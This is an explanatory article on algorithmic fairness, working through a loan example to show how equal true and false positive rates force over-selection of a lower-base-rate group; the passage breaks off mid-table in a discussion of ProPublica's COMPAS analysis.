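# Equal true and false positive rates when groups have different base rates

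## Groups, base rates and the errors a classifier can make

A lender has to decide on a loan before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay it. It predicts this from data on the applicant, such as income, debts and credit history, and from records of earlier borrowers. A rule that turns data like these into a yes or a no is a classifier. Courts, employers and hospitals also use classifiers, and algorithmic fairness is the study of whether they treat groups of people fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the field began with a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

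In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed an intuitively appealing test for such rules, which they called equalized odds. Among applicants who would repay, the lender should approve the same share in every group, and likewise among applicants who would default. But if groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a lender can pass the test only by giving the group with the lower repayment rate a larger share of the loans than its share of the applicants who would repay.

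### A worked example

Two groups, H and L, each contain 2,000 loan applicants. Each applicant's outcome is 1 if they would repay a loan and 0 if they would default. Refused applicants also have an outcome, although the lender never sees it. The example assumes that the lender's decision does not affect the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help.

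A group's base rate is the share of its members with outcome 1. The base rate is 60% in H, where 1,200 people would repay, and 30% in L, where 600 would. The example doesn't include a reason for this difference.

The gap is wide to make the arithmetic easy to see. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses a similar gap in an invented mortgage example, where a third of applicants with long careers repay on time, compared with a tenth of young applicants. Real gaps can be much smaller. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) uses a US household survey in which about 93% of people educated beyond high school reported paying their rent, mortgage and utilities, compared with 89% of everyone else.

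The lender has a risk score, which is the predicted probability that an applicant will repay, so a higher score means lower risk. For simplicity, the score takes only three values, which sort applicants into three bands.

| Predicted chance of repaying | Applicants in H | Of whom would repay | Applicants in L | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 850 | 765 | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 800 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
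| 10% | 350 | 35 | 1,100 | 110 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 600 |

This score is calibrated, meaning that in each group, the share of people with a given score who have outcome 1 equals that score. Of the 850 people in H with a score of 90%, 765 would repay, and of the 100 people in L with that score, 90 would. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example using default instead of repayment: among applicants given a 10% chance of default, black and white applicants should default at similar rates.

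Calibration is weaker than it may sound. A lender that knew nothing except group membership could give all of H a score of 60% and all of L a score of 30%, and that score would be calibrated too. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If both races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods where defaults are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Hu's objection that people belong to many groups at once, and no imperfect score is calibrated for all of them, even if it is calibrated for one pair.

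### Counting right and wrong decisions

The lender turns scores into decisions by picking a cutoff and approving everyone above it. The right cutoff depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose, as Barocas and colleagues do in a credit example, that a default loses the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan to someone with probability *p* of repaying is then worth making if *p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), or above 6/7, about 86%. This lender approves only the 90% band. If a default cost only as much as a repaid loan earned, the cutoff would fall to 50% and the lender would be indifferent about approving the middle band.

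Under the stricter rule, the lender approves 850 people in group H, of whom 765 would repay and 85 would default. It refuses 1,150, of whom 435 would have repaid (400 from the middle band and 35 from the bottom one) and 715 would have defaulted. These counts give five measures.

| Measure | What it is | Count in H | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the lender approves | 850 of 2,000 | 42.5% |
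| True positive rate (TPR) | Share approved among those who would repay | 765 of 1,200 | 63.75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share approved among those who would default | 85 of 800 | 10.6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share who would repay among those approved | 765 of 850 | 90% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share who would default among those refused | 715 of 1,150 | 62.2% |

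The TPR and the PPV have the same numerator, 765 people, but different denominators, and much of the argument about fairness is about which denominator matters. An applicant who would repay and wants to know their chances should look at the TPR, while a lender reviewing its loan book cares about the PPV.

The false positive rate (FPR) is easy to confuse with 1 minus the PPV. The FPR is the 85 bad loans divided by the 800 people who would default, or 10.6%. Dividing the bad loans by the 850 approvals gives 1 minus the PPV, which happens to be close, at 10%. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate with the number of approvals as the denominator, so its formula does not match the ones in the technical papers.

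The meaning of "positive" varies between applications. With loans it means the favourable decision, approval, and a false positive is someone who gets a loan and defaults on it. But an analyst predicting default will often label default as the positive outcome, which, as Barocas and colleagues note, swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a parolee, for whom the "positive" outcome may be a new crime. Selection is then a burden, and a false positive is a person flagged as dangerous who would not have committed a crime. Medical screening falls between these cases. In the diabetes example from Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues' 2023 expansion of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, selection means a blood test, which helps people who have the disease and inconveniences everyone else. Here, "positive"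 means the favourable decision except where selection is a burden.

Hardt and colleagues define two fairness criteria. Equalized odds holds when both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Equal opportunity is looser and requires only the same TPR. If the lender's treatment of H is fixed, equal opportunity would require it to approve the same share of L's 600 good borrowers, 63.75%, or about 383 people. Equalized odds would also require it to approve about 149 of the 1,400 people in L who would default. Lenders don't want to make such loans, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues offer the looser criterion. It protects the people who would repay and leaves open how the lender treats the rest.

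Neither criterion guarantees that the lender classifies applicants well. Suppose it ignored the score and tossed a coin for each applicant. It would approve about 600 of H's 1,200 good borrowers and 300 of L's 600, along with 400 of the 800 defaulters in H and 700 of the 1,400 in L. The true and false positive rates are both 50% in each group, so equalized odds holds. Approving everybody or nobody would also satisfy it, so the difficulty lies in satisfying it with a useful classifier.

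### What the lender cannot know

In each group, 800 people are in the 50% band. Half of them would repay, but the lender can't tell which half, because the score has already used everything in the data that bears on repayment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, build their model on the idea that people with the same data may well differ, but the procedure can't tell them apart. So whatever the lender does with the middle band, it makes 400 mistakes per group. If it approves them all, it makes 400 bad loans, and if it refuses them all, it turns away 400 good borrowers.

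The outer bands also produce errors. Someone who wanted only to minimize mistakes would approve everyone in the 90% band and refuse everyone in the 10% band. In H, this would result in 85 bad loans and 35 good borrowers refused. In L, the figures would be 10 and 110. That is 120 mistakes in each group, and including the middle band brings the minimum to 520 in each.

The two groups also tie on a more general measure. If a person's chance of repaying, given the data, is *r*, then the outcome has variance *r*(1 − *r*). *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistics paper, shows that the average of this variance is the part of a prediction's squared error that no rule using the same data can remove. The variance is 0.25 in the middle band and 0.09 in the other two. Each group has 800 people in the middle band and 1,200 outside it, so the average is 0.154 for both. Therefore,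 if the lender's rule treats good borrowers in L worse than good borrowers in H, the cause cannot be that the score leaves more uncertainty about whether people in L will repay.

Reich calls the general condition predictive uncertainty and defines it as having a TPR and an FPR strictly between 0 and 1 in each group, so the lender turns away at least one good borrower and approves at least one bad one in each group. This rules out approving everybody and approving nobody, which satisfy equalized odds trivially.

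We can learn very little about a person from a 50% score, even when the score is correct. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a patient's predicted risk is the rate of the disease among patients with the same recorded data. Recording something else about the patient changes the comparison group and therefore the predicted risk. Two patients with identical data can have different outcomes without the prediction being wrong.

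They also show a kind of uncertainty that the loan example leaves out. They fitted 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the handling of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. Even with 10,000 simulated patients to learn from, the models' estimates for the same patient spread over an average range of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models did well across patients as a whole. A real applicant's band may therefore depend quite a lot on who built the score. The example assumes that the bands are exactly right, which gives its lender better information than a real lender would have.

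Some of the uncertainty comes from bad data and could in principle go away. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, reports that when a phone company resells a defaulter's old SIM card, the new owner can inherit the old owner's debt record, including a blacklisting at the credit bureau. Some lenders there start doubtful applicants on a credit limit as low as 80 US cents and adjust it as they learn how the person behaves, so they risk little money to find out which half of the middle band someone belongs to.

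Suppose the lender could find out whether each applicant would repay. Each applicant would then score either 0% or 100%, and the lender would approve exactly the 1,200 people in H and the 600 in L who would repay. The TPR is 100% in both groups and the FPR is 0% in both, so equalized odds holds. L receives a third of the loans and has a third of the good borrowers. The selection rates still differ, at 60% in H and 30% in L, but only because the base rates do. Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage of equalized odds that it always permits the perfect predictor, whereas a rule requiring equal selection rates would forbid it here. The scores are also calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can have the same average for good borrowers in both groups, and the same average for bad borrowers in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

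Lenders cannot predict repayment perfectly, and the groups they lend to very often have different base rates. When base rates differ, lenders can equalize both TPRs and FPRs only by over-representing L, that is, by giving L a larger share of the approvals than its share of the people who would repay. One response is to accept this over-representation in order to give equally creditworthy people equal chances. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead defend dropping equal error rates and holding everyone to one cutoff on the most accurate score available. Reich proposes that the lender gather more data on applicants from L to identify more of the good borrowers among them. This can equalize the TPRs without over-representation, but L's FPR then stays below H's.

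## When equal error rates force over-selection of the lower-rate group

The result needs only a few lines of algebra. Take a group with base rate *b*, and a lender whose rule has a TPR of *t* and an FPR of *f*. People who would repay (repayers, for short) make up a share *b* of the group, and the lender approves a share *t* of them. Defaulters make up the other 1 − *b*, and the lender approves a share *f* of them. The selection rate is therefore *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, which rearranges to

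selection rate = *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*).

Under equalized odds, *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, so only *b* differs between H and L. When we subtract L's selection rate from H's, the *f* on its own cancels:

selection gap = base-rate gap × (*t* − *f*).

Garg and colleagues derived this equation in 2020, and Smola and Smola (2026) use it in *The Pokémon Theorem* to prove a bound on a classifier's errors. Since *t* − *f* can't exceed 1, the selection rates can't be further apart than the base rates. Equivalently, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) state in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, a classifier with equal error rates never has a wider selection gap than a perfect one. Imperfect prediction narrows the gap, which favours L.

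Suppose the lender chooses a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 26% for both groups, which its existing score makes possible.

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 888 of 1,200 | 444 of 600 |
| Defaulters approved | 208 of 800 | 364 of 1,400 |
| All approvals | 1,096 | 808 |
| Selection rate | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| PPV | 81% | 55% |
| NPV | 65% | 87% |

The base rates differ by 30 percentage points and the selection rates by 14.4, which is 30 times 0.48, the difference between the true and false positive rates. Group L has 33.3% of the repayers (600 of 1,800) but receives 42.4% of the loans (808 of 1,904).

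### Where the extra approvals come from

The selection rate formula works as if the lender approved loans in two batches, first a random share *f* of all applicants and then a further share *t* − *f* of the repayers. In the example, the first batch is 26% of 4,000 applicants, or 1,040 loans. The groups are the same size, so each gets 520. The second batch is 48% of the 1,800 repayers, or 864 loans. L has a third of the repayers, so it gets 288 of these loans, which brings its total to 808.

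No real lender works like this, but the arithmetic is the same, and it shows how far over-representation can go. As long as *t* is above *f*, L's share of the approvals lies between its share of the repayers and its share of the applicants. With the TPR held at 74%, L's share is 33.3% at an FPR of zero, 37.6% at 10%, 42.4% at 26%, and 50% at 74%, where the score no longer distinguishes repayers from defaulters.

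The groups don't have to be the same size. In the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, young applicants are a quarter of all applicants but only 9% of those who would repay on time. At a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, young applicants make up about 21% of the people selected.

A general proof can start from the number of approvals per repayer, which is the selection rate divided by the base rate:

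approvals per repayer = *t* + *f* × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

The fraction (1 − *b*)/*b* is the number of defaulters per repayer. L is over-represented exactly when it has more approvals per repayer than H, regardless of group sizes. Under equalized odds, the first term is the same for both groups. If *f* is above 0, the second term is larger in L because L has more defaulters per repayer (2.33, against 0.67 in H). If *f* is 0, the second term is also 0, and L's share of the approvals equals its share of the repayers. In the example, the lender makes 1.35 approvals per repayer in L and 0.91 in H.

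L can be over-selected even when the TPR is 1. A lender that approves every repayer and 26% of the defaulters approves 1,408 people in H and 964 in L, so L gets 40.6% of the loans. A lender that approves 48% of the repayers and no defaulters gives L 288 of its 864 loans, exactly a third. Approving defaulters at the same rate in both groups changes each group's share of the loans, but refusing repayers at the same rate does not.

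How much this matters depends on the base rates. In the household survey that Reich uses, the base rates are about 93% and 89%. With groups of equal size and the same true and false positive rates of 74% and 26%, L would have 48.9% of the repayers and 49.3% of the approvals, a difference that would be hard to notice or object to.

The algebra also applies when selection is a burden. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50% and 30%, a gap like those in arrest data between more and less heavily policed communities. With a single cutoff of 0.50 on a calibrated score, the FPR is 26.7% in the higher-rate group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its FPR to 26.9% and roughly equalizes the TPRs, but reduces that group's PPV from 68.5% to 53.9%. If the groups were the same size, the lower-rate group would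 then make up about 45% of the people selected, compared with 37.5% of those whose outcome is 1. If selection means a flag from the police, equalizing the error rates makes harmless people in that group almost three times as likely to be flagged.

### Reich's two results

A lender might also go further than equality and approve people in L at higher rates than people in H. Proposition 1 in Reich's paper covers this. It assumes predictive uncertainty and a lower base rate in L, and it applies to any rule under which L's TPR and FPR are both at least as high as H's. Under any such rule, L is over-represented. The proof uses the approvals per repayer:

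1. The first term, the TPR, is at least as large in L as in H, by assumption.
2. The second term is the FPR times the number of defaulters per repayer. L's FPR is at least as large as H's, which is above 0, and L has strictly more defaulters per repayer. So the second term is strictly larger in L.
3. The sum is therefore strictly larger in L, which means that L is over-represented.

Theorem 1 drops the condition on the FPR and assumes only that L's TPR is at least as high as H's. Then either L is over-represented, or L has a higher NPV than H and a PPV at least as high. To prove this, suppose L is not over-represented, so it has no more approvals per repayer than H.

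1. The PPV is the TPR divided by the approvals per repayer. (In H, 0.74 divided by 0.913 gives 81%.) L's TPR is at least as high as H's and L has no more approvals per repayer, so its PPV is at least as high.
2. A group has 1/*b* applicants per repayer, which is more in L than in H. Subtracting the approvals leaves the refusals, so L has strictly more refusals per repayer.
3. Among the people refused, the share who would have repaid is 1 minus the TPR, divided by the refusals per repayer. The numerator is no larger in L than in H and the denominator is strictly larger, so the share is smaller and L's NPV is higher.

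The last step holds only if H's TPR is below 1. If the lender approved every repayer in both groups, nobody it refused would have repaid, and both NPVs would be 100%.

A lender that gives L's repayers at least the same chance of approval as H's can therefore avoid over-representing L only if its decisions about L are more reliable. Its approvals must be right at least as often as in H, and its refusals must be right more often. The two outcomes in the theorem can occur together if L's TPR is higher than H's, but not if the TPRs are equal, because more approvals per repayer then means a lower PPV.

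This is why a lender under full equalized odds can't use greater accuracy in L to avoid over-selection. When the common FPR is above 0, L always has more approvals per repayer than H and therefore a lower PPV. In the example, PPV is 55% in L and 81% in H. The lender can see that gap in its own loan book, where 45% of L's borrowers default and 19% of H's do. It can't see that the TPRs are equal because, as Garg and colleagues point out, TPRs also depend on the people it refused.

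To equalize PPVs while keeping TPRs equal, the lender has to give up equal FPRs. Garg and colleagues show that equal TPRs and PPVs are compatible if FPRs can differ, and warn that the FPRs may have to differ a lot if the base rates do. In H, the lender approves 888 repayers and 208 defaulters. To match that PPV in L, where it approves 444 repayers, it can approve only 104 defaulters. L's FPR is then 7.4%, compared with 26% in H. L would receive 548 of the 1,644 approvals, exactly a third, and have an NPV of 89%.

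The lender's present score isn't good enough for this. Even with the best use of the score, approving 444 repayers in L means also approving 364 defaulters. The lender would need new information to identify 260 of those defaulters without rejecting any of the repayers.

### Four meanings of "over-selected"

At least four different comparisons could justify calling L "over-selected", and equalized odds forces only the one in the top row. The result above therefore does not by itself support stronger claims about favouring L.

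| Claim | When it is true under equalized odds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L's share of approvals is above its share of repayers | Whenever *f* is above 0 | True: 42.4% against 33.3% |
| L's selection rate is above its own base rate | When *f*(1 − *b*) is above *b*(1 − *t*) | True: 40.4% against 30% |
| L faces a lower bar than H at equal risk | Depends on how the scores are spread in each group | True in the 50% band |
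| The lender selects L more often than H | Only if *f* is above *t* | False: 40.4% against 54.8% |

The benchmark in the top row is a group's share of the repayers, as in Thorndike's 1971 rule for selection tests. If loans should instead be proportional to the number of applicants, L still gets too few, because it has half of the applicants but 42.4% of the loans.

A group's selection rate exceeds its base rate when the lender approves more defaulters than it refuses repayers. In L it approves 364 defaulters and refuses 156 repayers. In H the figures are 208 and 312, so H's selection rate is below its base rate. At these error rates, the two kinds of mistake would be equally common in a group with a base rate of 50%. L's selection rate can easily fall below its base rate while L remains over-represented. With a better score, a lender might reach a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%. It would then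 select 22% of L and 34% of H, both below their base rates, and L would still receive 39% of the loans.

Most people who object to equalized odds are probably objecting to the lower bar, and in the example they are right. To reach 74% and 26% with the three-band score, the lender approves about 89% of L's middle band and 31% of H's, although everyone in that band has the same 50% chance of repaying. But Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that a single cutoff on a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates even when base rates differ. A rule can be expressed as such a cutoff if, in each group, its PPV is at least as high as the cutoff and its NPV is higher than 1 minus the cutoff.

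Their construction gives everyone the rule approves a score equal to the PPV of that person's group, and everyone it refuses a score equal to 1 minus the group's NPV. In the example, the people approved in H would score 81% and those refused 35%. In L, the scores would be 55% and 13%. These scores are calibrated, and a lender with a cutoff of 50% would make the same 1,904 loans as before without looking at anyone's group. If the data supported no finer predictions than these, nobody could say that L faced a lower bar, but L would still be over-represented.

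In our example, however, the data do support finer predictions. The new score hides the three bands from the lender, so the lender no longer knows that it treats people with the same 50% chance differently. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates generally mean departing from the decisions that follow from the best available score, and that calibration doesn't change this. They also concede that the PPVs and NPVs must still differ between the groups. Their result does show that a lender can apply a common cutoff without using everything it knows, and that a group can be over-represented without separate cutoffs.

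The method also depends on what mistakes cost. The lender described earlier has a cutoff of 6/7, so L's PPV would have to be at least 6/7, and the common TPR would have to be at least 14 times the common FPR. With the example's data, that ratio can't exceed 6 in H. So no calibrated score built from these data gives this lender equal error rates at its cutoff unless the lender approves nobody.

For the bottom row, equalized odds gives H the higher selection rate under any rule that is better than chance. H's rate would be lower only if *f* were above *t*, which means the rule would select defaulters at a higher rate than repayers.

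### Asking for equal selection rates as well

Some people also want equal selection rates, a requirement known as statistical parity. The formula for the selection gap gives zero only if the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the lender's decisions are no better than chance.

Bargh and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with a mortgage example, in which a bank preselects some of 6,000 experienced and 2,000 young workers for a closer look. At a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It can lower both selection rates to 30% and keep the TPRs at 70%, but then the FPRs become 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones. Or it can keep both FPRs at 30% and select 35% of each group, but then the TPRs become 45% and 80%. The selection rate, TPR and FPR all match across the groups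 when each is 30%. The bank then selects 600 young workers, of whom 60 would repay on time, the same one in ten as among all young workers.

They also give a geometrical reason. On a plot of the TPR against the FPR, all the ways to select a given share *q* of a group lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the two groups' lines have different slopes and cross only once, at the point where the TPR and the FPR both equal *q*, regardless of how the cutoffs are chosen.

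This affects anyone who audits a classifier by its selection rates, a tempting method because it requires no outcome data. According to Bargh and colleagues, an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends statistical parity and does not explicitly mention error rates. Bargh and colleagues want auditors to check first whether base rates differ. If they do, unequal selection rates are compatible with equal error rates, while equal selection rates show that a classifier with any predictive value has unequal error rates.

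Smola and Smola work out how quickly a classifier loses its value as the selection rates approach each other. Let *p* be the share of all applicants who would repay, and suppose that equalized odds holds. Then

share of wrong decisions ≥ min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap).

The proof starts from the share of wrong decisions, which is *p*(1 − *t*) for repayers refused plus (1 − *p*)*f* for defaulters approved. Replacing both *p* and 1 − *p* with the smaller of the two cannot increase this total, so the share is at least min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − *t* + *f*). For any rule at least as good as chance, *t* − *f* equals the selection gap divided by the base-rate gap, and substituting that gives the bound.

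In the example, *p* is 45% and the selection gap is 48% of the base-rate gap, so the lender must get at least 23.4% of its decisions wrong, or 936 out of 4,000. It makes 1,040 mistakes, the fewest possible with this score. If it halved the selection gap to 7.2 points and kept the error rates equal, the lower bound would rise from 936 to 1,368. With no gap, the bound would be 1,800, as many mistakes as the lender would make by refusing everyone. The bound holds however good the data are, so even a lender that could predict perfectly would have to disregard that knowledge to meet both requirements.

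Statistical parity requires far fewer mistakes if error rates don't also have to be equal. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Zhao and Gordon that, under statistical parity, the shares of wrong decisions in the two groups must add up to at least the base-rate gap. Here the gap is 30 points, which means at least 600 mistakes across the two groups. A lender with perfect foresight could make exactly 600 by approving 900 people in each group, refusing 300 repayers in H and approving 300 defaulters in L.

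In practice a lender would probably accept rates that are only roughly equal. Smola and Smola show that, in this case, the difference between the TPR and the FPR in each group is at most the selection gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps, all divided by the base-rate gap. If the lender in the example allowed 5 points for the selection gap and 5 for the larger error-rate gap, the TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 33 points, compared with 48 points under equalized odds alone. The limit is looser when the groups' base rates are closer. In the Californian income data that Smola and Smola use, the base rates of white and non-white respondents differ by only 8.6 points, so the same two allowances would rule out nothing.

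## Why one cutoff gives the two groups different error rates

To equalize the error rates, the lender had to approve 89% of L's middle band and only 31% of H's. A lender that uses one cutoff for everyone can't approve different shares of the same band in each group. With three bands, its two realistic options are to approve only the 90% band or to approve the 50% band as well.

| | H, top band only | L, top band only | H, top two bands | L, top two bands |
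|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 765 of 1,200 | 90 of 600 | 1,165 of 1,200 | 490 of 600 |
| Defaulters approved | 85 of 800 | 10 of 1,400 | 485 of 800 | 410 of 1,400 |
| TPR | 63.8% | 15% | 97.1% | 81.7% |
| FPR | 10.6% | 0.7% | 60.6% | 29.3% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| NPV | 62.2% | 73.2% | 90% | 90% |

At both cutoffs, H has a higher TPR and FPR than L. Under the strict cutoff, someone in H who would repay is more than four times as likely to get a loan as someone in L who would repay. People who would default are also more likely to get a loan if they are in H.

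The error rates differ because the two groups' repayers are spread differently across the score bands. In H, 64% of repayers are in the top band, 33% in the middle and 3% at the bottom. In L, the shares are 15%, 67% and 18%. A cutoff treats everyone in a band alike, so a lender that refuses the middle band refuses most of L's repayers. L's defaulters also have lower scores than H's, so a smaller share of them get loans.

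Under the strict cutoff, L gets 100 of 950 loans, or 10.5%, although it has a third of the repayers. Under the lenient cutoff, it gets 900 of 2,550, or 35.3%. So L can be slightly over-represented relative to its share of repayers and still have the lower TPR. Reich notes that over-representation is typical where standards are low for everyone.

### How scores shrink towards the group average

Three bands could be a special case, so Reich also explains the pattern with a model in which the ability to repay varies continuously. An applicant with ability *A* above 0 would repay. The lender can't observe *A*, so it calculates the best possible estimate, *S*, from financial data. Ability is *S* plus an error that the data can't explain. In each group, *S* and the error are both normally distributed, and the error averages zero at every value of *S*.

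Let *μ* be a group's average ability and *γ* the share of the variation in ability within the group that the score captures. Among people whose true ability is *a*, the average score is

E[*S* given *a*] = (1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γa*.

In Reich's illustration, the average ability is 0 in H and −1 in L, and *γ* is 0.5 in both. An applicant with an ability of 1 is therefore 1 unit above the group average in H, but 2 units above it in L. The applicant's expected score is only half that distance above the group average, which makes it 0.5 in H and 0 in L. A lender with a cutoff between 0 and 0.5 would usually approve the applicant from H and refuse the equally able applicant from L.

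The scores are still unbiased. In both groups, people with a score of 0.5 have an average ability of 0.5. This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives the average score of people with the same ability, not the average ability of people with the same score. Someone in L with an ability of 1 is unusual for the group, and the data don't include everything that makes them unusual.

The gap in expected scores at a given ability is (1 − *γ*) times the difference between the group averages, which is half a point here. It would disappear if the data captured everything or if the averages were equal. The gap between the average scores of the two groups' repayers is wider, at about 0.65 points, because L's repayers also have a lower average ability. Theirs is 0.83, compared with 1.13 for H's, since fewer of them are far above zero. Shrinkage accounts for 0.5 points of the wider gap, and the difference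 in ability accounts for the other 0.15.

With these values, 50% of H and 24% of L would repay. Reich considers a strict cutoff of 1 and a lenient cutoff of −1. The strict cutoff gives a TPR of 29% in H and 9% in L, and the lenient one gives 97% in H and 88% in L. As in the loan example, L's repayers are at the greatest disadvantage when the lender accepts only the best applicants.

### Why hiding the group from the lender doesn't help

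The lender in Reich's model never sees which group an applicant belongs to. It sees data such as income and debts, which differ between the groups. Reich assumes that these data explain the whole difference in average ability, so telling the lender an applicant's group would change neither its estimate nor its best cutoff. The same is true in the loan example, because a 50% score means a 50% chance of repaying in both groups. Reich finds the same gap in error rates in the US household survey, with a score based only on assets, debts and income.

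In an older economic model, the decision-maker does use the group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, describe an employer who sees a worker's test score, which equals the worker's true skill plus a random error. A high score may be partly luck, so the employer discounts it towards the average of the worker's group:

predicted skill = (1 − *γ*) × group average + *γ* × test score.

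Here *γ* is the reliability of the test. With the same numbers as before, a test score of 1 gives a predicted skill of 0.5 for a worker from H and 0 for a worker from L. Averaging the predictions over all workers with the same true skill produces a formula with the same form as Reich's.

Hiding the group has different effects in the two models. If Aigner and Cain's employer couldn't see the group, it would have to judge everyone by the test. Equally skilled workers have the same average test score in both groups, so the half-point gap between them would disappear. In Reich's model, the shrinkage is already in the score when the lender receives it, so hiding the group from the lender wouldn't remove it. A test taken at a job interview is closer to Aigner and Cain's signal, while a credit score is closer to Reich's because it is itself a prediction from data.

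The effect of hiding the group depends on Reich's assumption that the data explain the whole difference between the groups. If people in L repaid less often than people in H with the same income and debts, a score that ignored the group would be too high for L and too low for H, so hiding the group would help L's applicants. Reich warns that removing other data can make the disparity worse, because it increases uncertainty and therefore shrinkage. But the disparity can't keep growing as more data are removed. A lender that deleted everything would give all 4,000 applicants a score of 45% and would have to treat them all alike, which would equalize the error rates but make the score useless.

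Aigner and Cain wouldn't necessarily call the gap discrimination. They say a group is discriminated against if its average pay is out of line with its average productivity. In the numbers above, H averages 0 in both ability and score, and L averages −1 in both, so there is no discrimination in this sense, even though members of L have expected scores half a point lower than equally able members of H. The averages still match because L has more people of low ability, whose scores are on average higher than their ability. Aigner and Cain accept that equally able people will often be paid differently, and regard this as inevitable when employers have imperfect information. They also doubt that such models explain much of the discrimination in real labour markets.

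### The pattern at every cutoff

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proved that H's advantage doesn't depend on normal distributions or on a particular cutoff. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. People with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, and that rate rises with the score. It doesn't have to equal the score, so a scale from 1 to 10 can qualify. Camp calls this monotonic calibration.
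2. The higher the score, the more common it is in H relative to L. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property. In the loan example, H has 0.32 applicants for every applicant from L in the bottom band, 1 in the middle band and 8.5 in the top band.

Under these assumptions, at any cutoff that selects some people and rejects others, H has a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR than L. Its PPV is at least as high as L's, and its NPV is no higher. The PPVs are equal if everyone above the cutoff has the same chance of outcome 1, and the NPVs are equal if everyone below it does. Both cases occur in the example, where the two groups' PPVs are 90% under the strict cutoff and their NPVs are 90% under the lenient one.

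The second assumption holds for many common distributions, including two normal distributions with the same spread, as in Reich's model. Camp also cites work by Gaebler and Goel that found it held in models of reoffending, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions. The assumption is about the scores a model produces, so an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true risk. It can fail if L's scores are more spread out than H's, so the theorem might not apply if the model had better data on L.

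Camp also sets a minimum size for the gaps. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, or 1 minus the TPR. At least one of these must be true:

- L's false negative rate divided by H's is at least H's base rate divided by L's, which is 2 in the example.
- H's FPR divided by L's is at least L's share of defaulters divided by H's (70% over 40%, or 1.75).

Suppose the groups are the same size. L has half as many repayers as H, so if the lender refuses at least as many repayers in L as in H, L's false negative rate must be at least twice H's. If it refuses fewer in L, then H must outnumber L at some score below the cutoff, because repayment rates at each score are equal. By the second assumption, H then outnumbers L at every higher score too, so the lender approves more defaulters in H than in L. H also has fewer defaulters in total, so its false positive rate must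 be at least 1.75 times L's.

Under the strict cutoff, the false negative rates are 85% in L and 36% in H, a ratio of 2.3, and the ratio of the FPRs is 14.9. Under the lenient cutoff, the FNR ratio is 6.3 and the FPR ratio is 2.1. Camp reports that fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculate ratios like these, and that according to some toolkits, a fair model must have ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. In the example, no calibrated score with a single cutoff could pass that test for both error rates if Camp's second assumption held.

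A single cutoff must also meet at least one of two similar conditions on selection. Either H's selection rate is at least twice L's, or L's rejection rate is at least 1.75 times H's. The first condition means that L's share of the approvals is no larger than its share of the repayers. The second means that L's share of the refusals is at least as large as its share of the defaulters. The strict cutoff meets only the first condition, and the lenient cutoff meets only the second. A single cutoff can therefore over-represent L among the people approved only if it also fully represents or over-represents L among the people refused.

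### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica accused the COMPAS risk tool of bias against black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked for new arrests over the next two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted everyone with a 5 or more as higher risk. Here the "positive" outcome is a new arrest, selection is a burden, and black defendants are the higher-rate group.

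| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
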